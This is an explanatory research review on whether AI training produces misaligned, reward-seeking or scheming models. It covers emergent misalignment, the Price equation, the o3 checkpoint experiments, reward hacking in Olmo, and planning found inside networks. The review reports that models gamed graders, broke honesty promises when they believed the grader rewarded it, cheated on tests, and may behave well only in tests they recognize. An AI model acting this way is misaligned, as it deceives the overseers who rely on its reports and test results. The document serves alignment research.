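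Researchers disagree about what makes the change so broad. One explanation is that the model learned to represent malicious characters in pretraining, and the new examples activate that representation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports strong evidence for this. Removing a small set of internal patterns that represent such characters from the model's activity throughout the extra training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the patterns to a model without the extra training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

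Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They measured how close 822 test questions were to the training examples in the original model's internal activity. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. When they changed only the form of the training examples, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. An internal pattern linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code was also not the same in one trained on medical advice, and removing it from the second model made that model's behaviour worse.

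Different data could still have activated a shared representation of malicious characters to different degrees. On both accounts, what the model had learned before the extra training strongly influenced the result.

The size of the effect is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different model judges the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that mixing in other data or adding harmless training can hide the misalignment from general tests, while the model remains misaligned on prompts that resemble the original examples.

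### Which results could counting have predicted?

The counting argument is right that high scores don't show which of several compatible rules a network has learned, as with the agent that hoarded keys and the mouse that went to the empty corner. But if every compatible rule were equally likely, we would expect these agents to behave almost arbitrarily in new situations, and they did something that had worked in training. Similarly, most functions that write insecure code would answer "I am bored" with gibberish, but the real model gave harmful answers that people could understand.

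Data and training methods explain much more. Moving a few coins, describing code as course material or penalizing changes on other subjects altered what the networks learned. A count weighted by simplicity or volume could fit all these results afterwards, but it could predict them only if someone chose the weighting in advance. Li and colleagues come closer to a usable forecast because they measure the distances before the extra training begins, but they still need earlier experiments to know that distance matters.

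These results are weaker evidence about schemers. The networks misbehaved openly as soon as researchers gave them unfamiliar inputs, whereas a schemer would try to behave well in any test it recognized.

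## Does training on reward produce a model that seeks reward?

A schemer tries to score well in training for the sake of some later goal. A model might also aim for a high score in every task without any later goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that more RL should make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it, because it works across the many kinds of task developers train them on. Each kind has its own requirements, but a model that works out what the grader rewards and supplies it will score well on all of them.

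A model that tries to do each task as intended will also score well if the graders are accurate. If it earns the same reward as a model that seeks reward, the argument gives no reason to expect one more than the other. In 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra pointed out that graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader checks a program with ten tests. An honest attempt at a general solution passes seven, while a program that only stores the expected answers passes all ten. A model that aims for the score will earn more in such cases.

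### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputed the conclusion that training on reward produces a model that seeks reward. In methods such as REINFORCE, reward is a number in the formula that updates the network's parameters. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded output. The network doesn't need to receive this number as an input or have any concept of it.

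In one of his examples, a person trains an AI system by pressing a reward button when it puts rubbish in a bin. The system's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens responses such as grabbing nearby rubbish. Later the system learns what the button does. It can work out that pressing the button itself would change its parameters and make it press the button more often, but nothing in its training so far has given it a reason to want that. In the same way, someone who has never taken an addictive drug can predict that taking it would make them want more, and avoid it for that reason.

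Turner points out that knowing what training selects for doesn't establish how the trained network works. RL makes high-scoring outputs more likely, but that doesn't show the network produces them because they score highly. Krueger's classifier and the wasps that adjust their sex ratios are products of selection that don't aim at what the selection favours.

The most important reply is that a language model may think about reward while earning it, which the rubbish collector never did. Pretraining text includes plenty about RL, graders and tests. If a model reasons that "the tests probably cover only these cases" just before it produces a rewarded output, then on Turner's own account training strengthens that reasoning too. The objection is also weaker for systems that plan with a learned estimate of future reward, since they choose actions for their predicted reward, but most language models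 don't work this way. A schemer could also pursue reward without valuing it.

Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Whether RL produces such models then depends on how often models reason about their graders during training, and on whether that reasoning earns more reward than the alternatives.

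### The Price equation

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a formula for how any trait changes in a training step. A trait can be any measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity.

Let p be the probability of an output before the step, and let s be its trait score, for example 1 if the output flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's average level is E[s], the probability-weighted average of the scores. The step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω, so its new probability is ωp. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ω must be 1. If the step also changes an output's trait score by Δs, the new average level is:

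E[ω(s + Δs)] = E[ωs] + E[ωΔs]

To find the change, we subtract the old level, E[s]. Because E[ω] = 1, we can write the old level as E[ω]E[s]. The difference E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive when the outputs that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. So:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The first term is called selection, and the second is called transmission.

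Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs and only the first has the trait. A training step multiplies the first output's probability by 1.2 and the second's by 0.8. The selection term is:

(0.5 × 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0) − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1

The trait's frequency therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The transmission term is zero for traits of this kind, because an answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. The term can be nonzero if we measure the trait inside the network. For example, if the step also lowered the internal measurement for the first output from 1 to 0.9, the transmission term would be 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the average would rise only to 0.54.

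A trait can spread even if the reward doesn't depend on it, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that training makes more likely. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's experiment with silver foxes. He bred the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails.

The equation makes the problem with the argument for reward-seeking more precise. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs come from reasoning about its grader, and these outputs score the same on average as the rest. The covariance between score and this kind of reasoning is then zero, so if training reweights outputs only by their scores, the share stays at 10%. Reward-seeking has to score better than the alternatives to spread in this way.

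### A model that learned to follow hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." They rewarded only correct answers, whether or not those answers matched the hint. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and some runs had no hints.

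The researchers measured sycophancy, here meaning how far a hint sways the model, on 512 new questions. They gave the model each question with two different wrong hints and checked whether its answer changed to match. After 100 training steps, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while the others hardly followed any. At the end of training, the change calculated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

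The comparison with floppy ears doesn't fit this case very well, because following a hint that is usually right does produce correct answers, while floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame. The model learned a shortcut that the reward favoured during training and kept using it when the hints were wrong.

A second experiment tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity while it trained on arithmetic word problems. The researchers chose five features that were associated with correct answers at the start, five associated with wrong answers and five associated with neither. They trained only the later layers of the network, so a given output's score on these features couldn't change and the transmission term was zero. Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers less active. The correlation between the calculated and measured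 changes was 0.98.

The equation holds mathematically for any process that reweights a population, including breeding foxes and training networks, so these close matches are not evidence for a theory of training. A poor match would have meant that the researchers had measured something badly. They calculated ω by comparing the model's probabilities before and after each step, so they could calculate it only once the step was over.

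To forecast a change, we have to know the covariance in advance, and the covariance depends on the model and its training. The same starting model with the same reward became sycophantic when the hints were right half the time but not when they were right a quarter of the time. The covariance can also change quickly. In the second experiment, the features levelled off after about three to five steps, though the model's accuracy kept improving. Their initial link with reward predicted which way they would move but not how far. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them.

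### Does more varied training favour reward-seeking?

Other researchers have tried to predict when the covariance will favour reward-seeking. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They developed it because most earlier arguments about these pressures were purely verbal. The framework predicts that if developers spread a fixed amount of computation over more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

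A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose developers can afford 1,000 training updates and divide them equally among several environments. In each environment the model can use a local habit that works only there, or a general strategy that works everywhere. The general strategy starts out 100 times rarer. Each update multiplies the weight of the local habit by 1.02 and the weight of the general strategy by 1.01:

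| Environments | Updates in each | Growth of each local habit | Growth of the general strategy | General strategy to local habit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 million times | 21,000 times | 1 to 1.9 million |
| 2 | 500 | 20,000 times | 21,000 times | 1 to 95 |
| 4 | 250 | 141 times | 21,000 times | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 times | 21,000 times | 29 to 1 |

Each local habit grows only on updates from its own environment, while the general strategy grows on updates from every environment. With ten environments, the general strategy easily overtakes the local habits, even though it starts later and grows more slowly on each update.

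An earlier mathematical model, in *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. It compares reasoning about reward with behaviours that earn reward without it. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is varied enough. The variety needed follows a nearly straight line when plotted against initial rarity on logarithmic scales, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety needed for it to dominate grows by a roughly constant factor.

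Both our table and the earlier model assume that what a trained model learns in one environment carries over to the others. A comment on *Physics of RL* makes this condition explicit. If a model learned to satisfy graders of code and graders of mathematics as two unrelated skills, each skill would be another local habit. The comment suggests that reward-seeking has another advantage, because a model that reasons explicitly about reward might find better strategies sooner, even if its first attempts do badly.

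Doing what the developers intended is also a general strategy, so variety in the training environments doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over it. Reward-seeking will prevail only if it is more common at the start of training, improves faster, or earns more reward because some graders make mistakes. Adding many environments with accurate graders might strengthen both strategies equally.

The same high-scoring behaviour can also come from different motivations. As *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* explains, a motivation in this literature is an internal feature that influences many outputs and need not involve any feeling. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, gives the example of inoculation prompting, in which developers try to make cheating during training count as following instructions. They hope training will then strengthen obedience without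 affecting reward-seeking. Puria warns that it may strengthen reward-seeking anyway, and that nobody can yet predict which will happen.

### Forecasts from the model before RL

In a training method called GRPO, a model attempts each problem several times. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average for that group of attempts. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Some versions also divide the advantages by the spread of the group's scores.

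*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this to predict how a behaviour will spread. Let π be the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā its average advantage, and c a constant that depends on the training method. In each batch of training, the logarithm of the behaviour's weight increases by:

c × π × Ā

If c is 0.1 and Ā is 0.5, a behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts gains 0.005 per batch, while an equally useful one that appears in 1% gains 0.0005. Common behaviours therefore gain more at first, which *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls a rich-get-richer effect. Our table of environments left out this effect, which would make a general strategy that started 100 times rarer grow much more slowly at first.

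The Beam researchers estimated the constant from a single run and then forecast how much reward would rise in other runs. For these forecasts they used only the checkpoint from before RL, which had been trained on examples of good answers. That checkpoint helped predict which behaviours the model would have later, but RL could still change their frequency greatly. They could predict these changes more accurately by combining how common a behaviour was at the start with its advantage under the reward.

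These forecasts could have turned out wrong, unlike a calculation with the Price equation. But they predicted gains in the rewards the developers had chosen. To forecast a side effect such as reward-seeking with the same formula, researchers would need to measure how common it is at the start and how much advantage it brings in each environment.

The report also derives that reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of scores within groups. When half of all attempts pass a test, the standard deviation is 0.5. It falls to about 0.22 when 95% pass, and to zero when all attempts in a group pass or all fail. Training therefore slows as the model approaches the best it can already achieve with several attempts.

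### Behaviours that the model hardly ever tries

On this account, a very rare behaviour should hardly spread, however useful it is. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small language models previously trained only on 9 million puzzle games.

In these games a player has to get past obstacles, such as a locked chest, and has two tools for each. A key normally opens the chest 80% of the time. But 5% of the chests have changed, and only the other tool, for example a hammer, will open those. Each failure with the key makes it more likely that the chest has changed. After two failures, the probability is:

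0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.57

If the player has one try left, the key will work with probability 0.43 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34 and the hammer with probability 0.57, so switching to the hammer is better.

Before RL, the models switched from the key to the hammer about as often as the chest was likely to have changed, like the player they had learned from. After two failures, they chose the hammer with a probability of 56%, which RL raised to 77%. After one failure, when the key is still the better choice, RL lowered the probability of switching from 22% to 10%. RL therefore didn't simply strengthen the most familiar action.

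The researchers then made early switching rarer in the original games. When at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures was a switch, none of 90 RL runs learned to switch early. RL made early switching even rarer because the key continued to earn rewards.

When switching to the alternative tool was somewhat more common, the model usually learned to do it for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. Out of 210 runs, it learned to switch on none of them in 138, on all nine in 53, and on some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during RL, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general skill of trying the other tool after the first one fails.

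Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found a number they could calculate before training that predicted which runs would succeed. They counted the groups in which they expected at least one attempt to switch and win:

| Expected successful groups | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| 35 | about half |
| 80 | about 9 in 10 |

The total number of attempts was a worse predictor of whether a run learned to switch. With groups of 256, a budget of 102,400 attempts covers only 400 problems. About 20 of these have a changed obstacle, so no more than about 20 groups can succeed. With groups of 256, one run in ten learned to switch, compared with nine in ten with groups of 4.

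The researchers gave the models four to eight times more training on a switch that no run had learned before. Of 20 runs, 15 then learned it, and the count had predicted 15.1. The count remained the best predictor when they changed the training method in twelve ways, although the number of successful groups a run needed changed. Their largest model had only 85 million parameters, so the figure of 35 probably won't apply to large language models.

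These results support part of Turner's argument. If a model almost never reasons about its grader before RL, or never succeeds when it does, training may not develop the habit. But they also support the assumption that general strategies carry over between environments, since a few dozen successes could teach a model to switch strategies in every environment. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests that developers should try to influence which motivations a model acts on during training, because the reward can affect only those.

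### Testing checkpoints of o3

We can't identify a reward-seeker from its scores when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. Both copies then did the same task. A model that only cared about its developers' wishes would follow the leadership in both cases, while a reward-seeker would follow the grader.

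According to OpenAI, the documents imitate academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and the researchers used them because models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognized a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

They applied the method to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

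| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents about finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. The documents about honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises. It could evidently keep a promise, but whether it did depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted.

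The researchers also ran 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When neither party was a grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were simply more easily influenced by documents of any kind.

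Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to exploit flaws in tests. Its behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

The o3 results are good evidence that RL can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about its grader. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward strengthens only thoughts about the task. But Turner's main claim was that models won't come to value reward for its own sake, and the method can't test that. A model that wanted approval as an end would try to satisfy the grader, and so would one that wanted approval as a way to avoid being retrained. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so we can't infer how the released o3 would have behaved.

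### Why did Olmo 3 behave differently?

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect on checkpoints from before and after the RL stage of Olmo 3, the open model family that Alparslan and colleagues tested for signs of instrumental convergence. Vigji taught the model contrasting beliefs about its grader in the same way, but RL did not make it a reward-seeker.

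The results may differ because the two models trained on different tasks. OpenAI has not published the details of o3's training, but it probably involved much more RL and a wider range of environments. Olmo 3's RL relied heavily on problems whose answers a program can check. If variety favours reward-seeking, as Trait Selection Decomposition and the earlier model predict, we would expect a weaker effect in Olmo. But one could explain almost any failed replication this way. To test this explanation, researchers would have to train copies of one model with the same amount of RL and vary only the number of environments.

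The accuracy of the graders may matter more. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem is hard to cheat, so a model gains little by thinking about the program instead of the problem. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that learned to cheat during RL and then also behaved badly in other situations, so Olmo models can learn from a flawed grader. If the contrasting documents had a large effect on that model but not on one trained with accurate graders, this would be strong evidence that grading mistakes cause reward-seeking.

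The models may also have differed before RL began. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the outputs of Olmo models included statements that they might be in a test. Such statements almost never appeared during pretraining. The rate rose when the models trained on examples of good answers, fell sharply when they trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during RL. In the 32-billion-parameter version, about three more weeks of RL roughly doubled it. A model may need to notice a test before it can learn to try to please a grader, though the two are different. If the training on pairs also removed most reasoning about graders, RL would have had few examples of it to reinforce, and a longer run might have produced a different result.

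## Do trained networks contain the planning and world models that the arguments assume?

A model that seeks reward has to predict how its grader will score an answer, and an agent that avoids shutdown to finish a task has to predict what would happen if someone switched it off. The arguments about both therefore assume that a capable network has a world model, meaning internal information about the likely results of each action, and that it uses this information to plan. Some researchers have tried to prove these mechanism claims from a system's success alone, while others have looked for the mechanisms inside trained networks.

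### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that anything that controls a system well has to model it. A regulator keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, as a cow's body keeps its blood temperature steady. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when they vary less.

Suppose a room is sometimes hot and sometimes cold, and a regulator can heat it or cool it. If the regulator heats the room when it is cold and cools it when it is hot, the room is always mild. If it occasionally cooled a cold room, the outcomes would vary more, so it would not be optimal. Conant and Ashby showed that, in any given state of the system, all the actions an optimal regulator takes must lead to the same outcome. It might as well always take the same one. The simplest optimal regulator therefore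 has one fixed action for each state:

action = h(state)

Conant and Ashby called a regulator a model of a system if its action is a function of the system's state, and concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But this can be any function, even a constant one. If closing a shutter kept a room mild in all weather, a regulator that always kept the shutter closed would count as a model of the weather. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator never has to infer it.

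The same essay describes conditions under which a regulator would need a real model. Suppose a regulator sees a number from 1 to 4 and will later be asked either whether the number is even or whether it is greater than 2. To be ready for either question, it has to remember the exact number. If it only ever had to say whether the number was even, it could forget the rest. The essay proves that if the later tasks are varied enough, an optimal regulator that stores as little information as possible stores exactly the probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states. But gradient descent doesn't guarantee that a network will be optimal or that it will store as little as possible.

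Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates, though the beliefs may be trivial. This preserves the broad claim by treating the model as part of the observer's description.

### A world model from success at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and follows a fixed rule for choosing actions. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's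 probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals to measure the environment. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. We ask the robot to press either a red or a blue button, then push the door ten times. If it chooses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it chooses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times.

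| r | Chance of success with red | Chance of success with blue | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

An optimal robot switches from blue to red when r goes from 6 to 7. Someone who knew nothing about the door could infer from this that it opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide. By repeating the procedure for every state and action, we could reconstruct the whole environment from the robot's choices.

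An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less accurate. If P is the true probability and P̂ is our estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.7 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal agent. If it succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent, the error is still at most about 0.09. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate world model if it can pursue long enough goals.

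Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The reconstructed world models were still fairly accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that we can't put any useful limits on the environment's probabilities by watching such agents. For example, if one button opens a door 70% of the time and another does so 40% of the time, the agent has to have learned which button is better, but it would make the same choice if the chances were 99% and 98%. The theorem may also not apply to an agent that succeeds at only a narrow range of goals, and even a very capable agent may have learned little about rare events.

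*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. It also covers agents that see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance, not success at every goal, and finds that agents in partly hidden environments need a memory that works like a set of beliefs.

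These are mathematical claims about the world's real probabilities, so they are much more informative than a utility function fitted to the agent's behaviour. But as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem without planning. The agent also receives its goals from outside, so the theorem doesn't show that it has any of its own.

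### Could an imitator contain a dangerous planner?

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed that training might produce what they called a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. If that objective differed from its developers' and the network understood its situation, it might become a schemer, behaving well only until training ended.

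In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a network trained only to imitate people is unlikely to gain total control over humanity. No human has ever done this, so a network that did would be a very poor imitator. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments that an imitator could still contain a dangerous agent.

Yudkowsky, the source of two of these arguments, pointed out that a network must be able to plan in order to imitate people who plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that it only needs to plan as people do, which is fairly well but a bit lazily. Working out a plan also has no effect on the world unless something carries it out. For example, a network might work out which emails would get a computer manufactured, but nobody will make the computer if the emails are never sent.

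Yudkowsky also suggested that a good predictor would need a part that decides what to think about, and that this part might seize resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's decisions have only ever affected the network's own calculation. A simple world model in which those decisions affect nothing else could explain everything the part has experienced, so it would have no reason to influence the outside world.

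Cohen and Hutter argue that gradient descent would gradually remove the hidden agent in Hubinger's scenario. The network would need one part to work out what a person would do and another, the agent, to decide whether to do it. During training the agent always decides to do it, so replacing the agent with a constant "yes" would work equally well, and its parameters would be more useful for improving the imitation. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive, partly because the two parts might share parameters.

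Their case is fairly convincing for networks that only predict text, but developers also train leading language models with RL. A model that runs code and reads the results has plenty of evidence that its outputs affect the outside world. Cohen and Hutter themselves regard RL agents that plan over the long term as a serious danger. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes current language models as RL agents that developers penalize for departing from a purely predictive model, and argues that this penalty can be an unreliable restraint.

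Cohen and Hutter also accept that a network may have to simulate human planning to predict what people do. Whether networks learn to plan is therefore a separate question from whether their planning is dangerous, and researchers can investigate the first question by looking inside the networks.

### Planning inside game-playing networks

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which can propose a move without the search program. It uses difficult puzzles with a single best line of play, where simple rules would probably fail.

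One of their methods was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, replaced its internal activity on one square with activity from an altered position, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the right move. The effect was unusually large for squares where a piece would land later in the best line. The researchers also found components that carry information between the squares of later and earlier moves. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple formula applied to the network's internal activity, which predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

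The probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network can hold information without using it. But the patching results show that the network's choice of move depends on activity connected with later moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions, so we can't predict its mistakes from a fixed limit as we could with the three-move chess program.

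Someone who correctly identifies a network's planning mechanism may still predict the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network seems to find the right solution and then abandon it. It repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to check whether the look-ahead failed, and concludes that other learned preferences overrode it.

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network had an internal plan, which predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance and also affected them. The plan became longer and better during the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start, which gave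 it more time to calculate, and the researchers found that training had encouraged this.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how the network plans. Its memory contains several grids of numbers laid out like the level, each associated with a direction. High activity at a square in one of these grids means that the network will push a box in that direction if one is there. Suppose a box is at square 1 of a corridor and its target is at square 5. Activity in the grid for pushing right spreads forward from square 1 to square 2, and backward from the target to squares 4 and 3. Once the two trails meet, the network has a plan for four pushes. Obstacles produce negative values, which keep plans from running through walls.

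The developers trained the network with an RL method that does not include a world model, and nobody programmed the network to plan. Part of Hubinger's hypothesis is therefore true, since ordinary training can produce a network that works out a sequence of actions before taking them. But the plans serve the task that training rewarded, and they are not evidence of an objective that extends beyond the current level.

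Language models can also plan over short distances. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a rhyme for the end of a line of verse before it starts writing the line. When they suppressed the internal pattern for the planned word, the model ended the line with a different rhyming word. Choosing a word one line ahead is planning, although it is far simpler than the long-term planning that arguments about power-seeking assume.

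### Rules of thumb and false laws

Networks can also do well without a general method. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic largely by combining many simple rules of thumb, each responding to a pattern in the numbers. For example, when a model adds 47 and 28, one rule might favour answers between 70 and 79 and another might favour answers that end in 5. Only 75 fits both. Unlike the networks that learned modular addition, a network built this way has no single procedure from which we could predict its answer to every sum.

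Accurate predictions don't show that a network has learned the laws behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, tested a transformer that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. The researchers gave it a small amount of data on a new task to see how it would generalize, since the world model it had learned should influence its guesses. When the task was to predict the forces on the planets, the law that best fit its answers was nonsense and bore no resemblance to Newton's law of gravity.

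A predictor can be accurate in familiar cases without using Newton's law of gravitation. If a planet moves 30° around a circle every month, we can predict its position for years by adding 30° for each month. But this rule would give the wrong positions if another large planet passed nearby, while Newton's law would still let us calculate the new path.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares the two kinds of knowledge to Kepler's description of the shapes of orbits and Newton's account of the forces that produce them. It reports that the original failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data. It also argues that a transformer's inductive biases influence which kind of world model it learns.

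This result doesn't conflict with the theorem by Richens and colleagues. In the theorem, a world model is only an accurate set of probabilities for what happens next, and it need not include the reasons. The orbit predictor also never had to choose actions or pursue goals.

### Testing an account of a network

A network can give the same answers as an algorithm without using that algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a stricter test than comparing answers. If a variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network's activity, changing that activity should affect the network's answer in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's.

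*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates causal abstraction with a task psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. A network receives two pairs of objects and has to output yes if both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. A natural algorithm uses one internal variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and answers yes if the two variables are equal.

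Researchers run the network on two different inputs, then copy the activity that supposedly represents the first variable from one run into the other. With letters as the objects, the algorithm makes this prediction:

| Run | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA, BB | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CD, EF | No | No | Yes |
| AA, BB with the first variable copied from CD, EF | No | Yes | No |

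The network outputs "yes" for both original inputs, so if it outputs "no" after the swap, it probably isn't just repeating a stored answer. The researchers do this with many inputs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Researchers also have to find where the network stores each variable, and trained networks usually spread information over many neurons. Suppose each variable is 1 if its pair matches and 0 otherwise, and that one neuron holds the sum of the two variables while another holds the first minus the second. If both pairs match, the neurons hold 2 and 0. Neither neuron alone represents the first variable, but we can recover it by adding the two neurons' values and halving the result. To change the first variable from 1 to 0 without changing the second, we would set the neurons to 1 and −1.

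Geiger and his colleagues had earlier looked for this algorithm in a network that had learned the task. They could not match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons, but they succeeded once they allowed simple (linear) combinations of this kind.

### When every algorithm fits

There is no obvious reason to allow only linear combinations, since a network might store information in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on how researchers translate activity into variables, almost any algorithm passes the test in almost any network. Their theorem requires five conditions:

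- We could, in principle, list all the possible inputs.
- Every layer of the network preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer could produce any of the possible answers, given the right activity.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit.
- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

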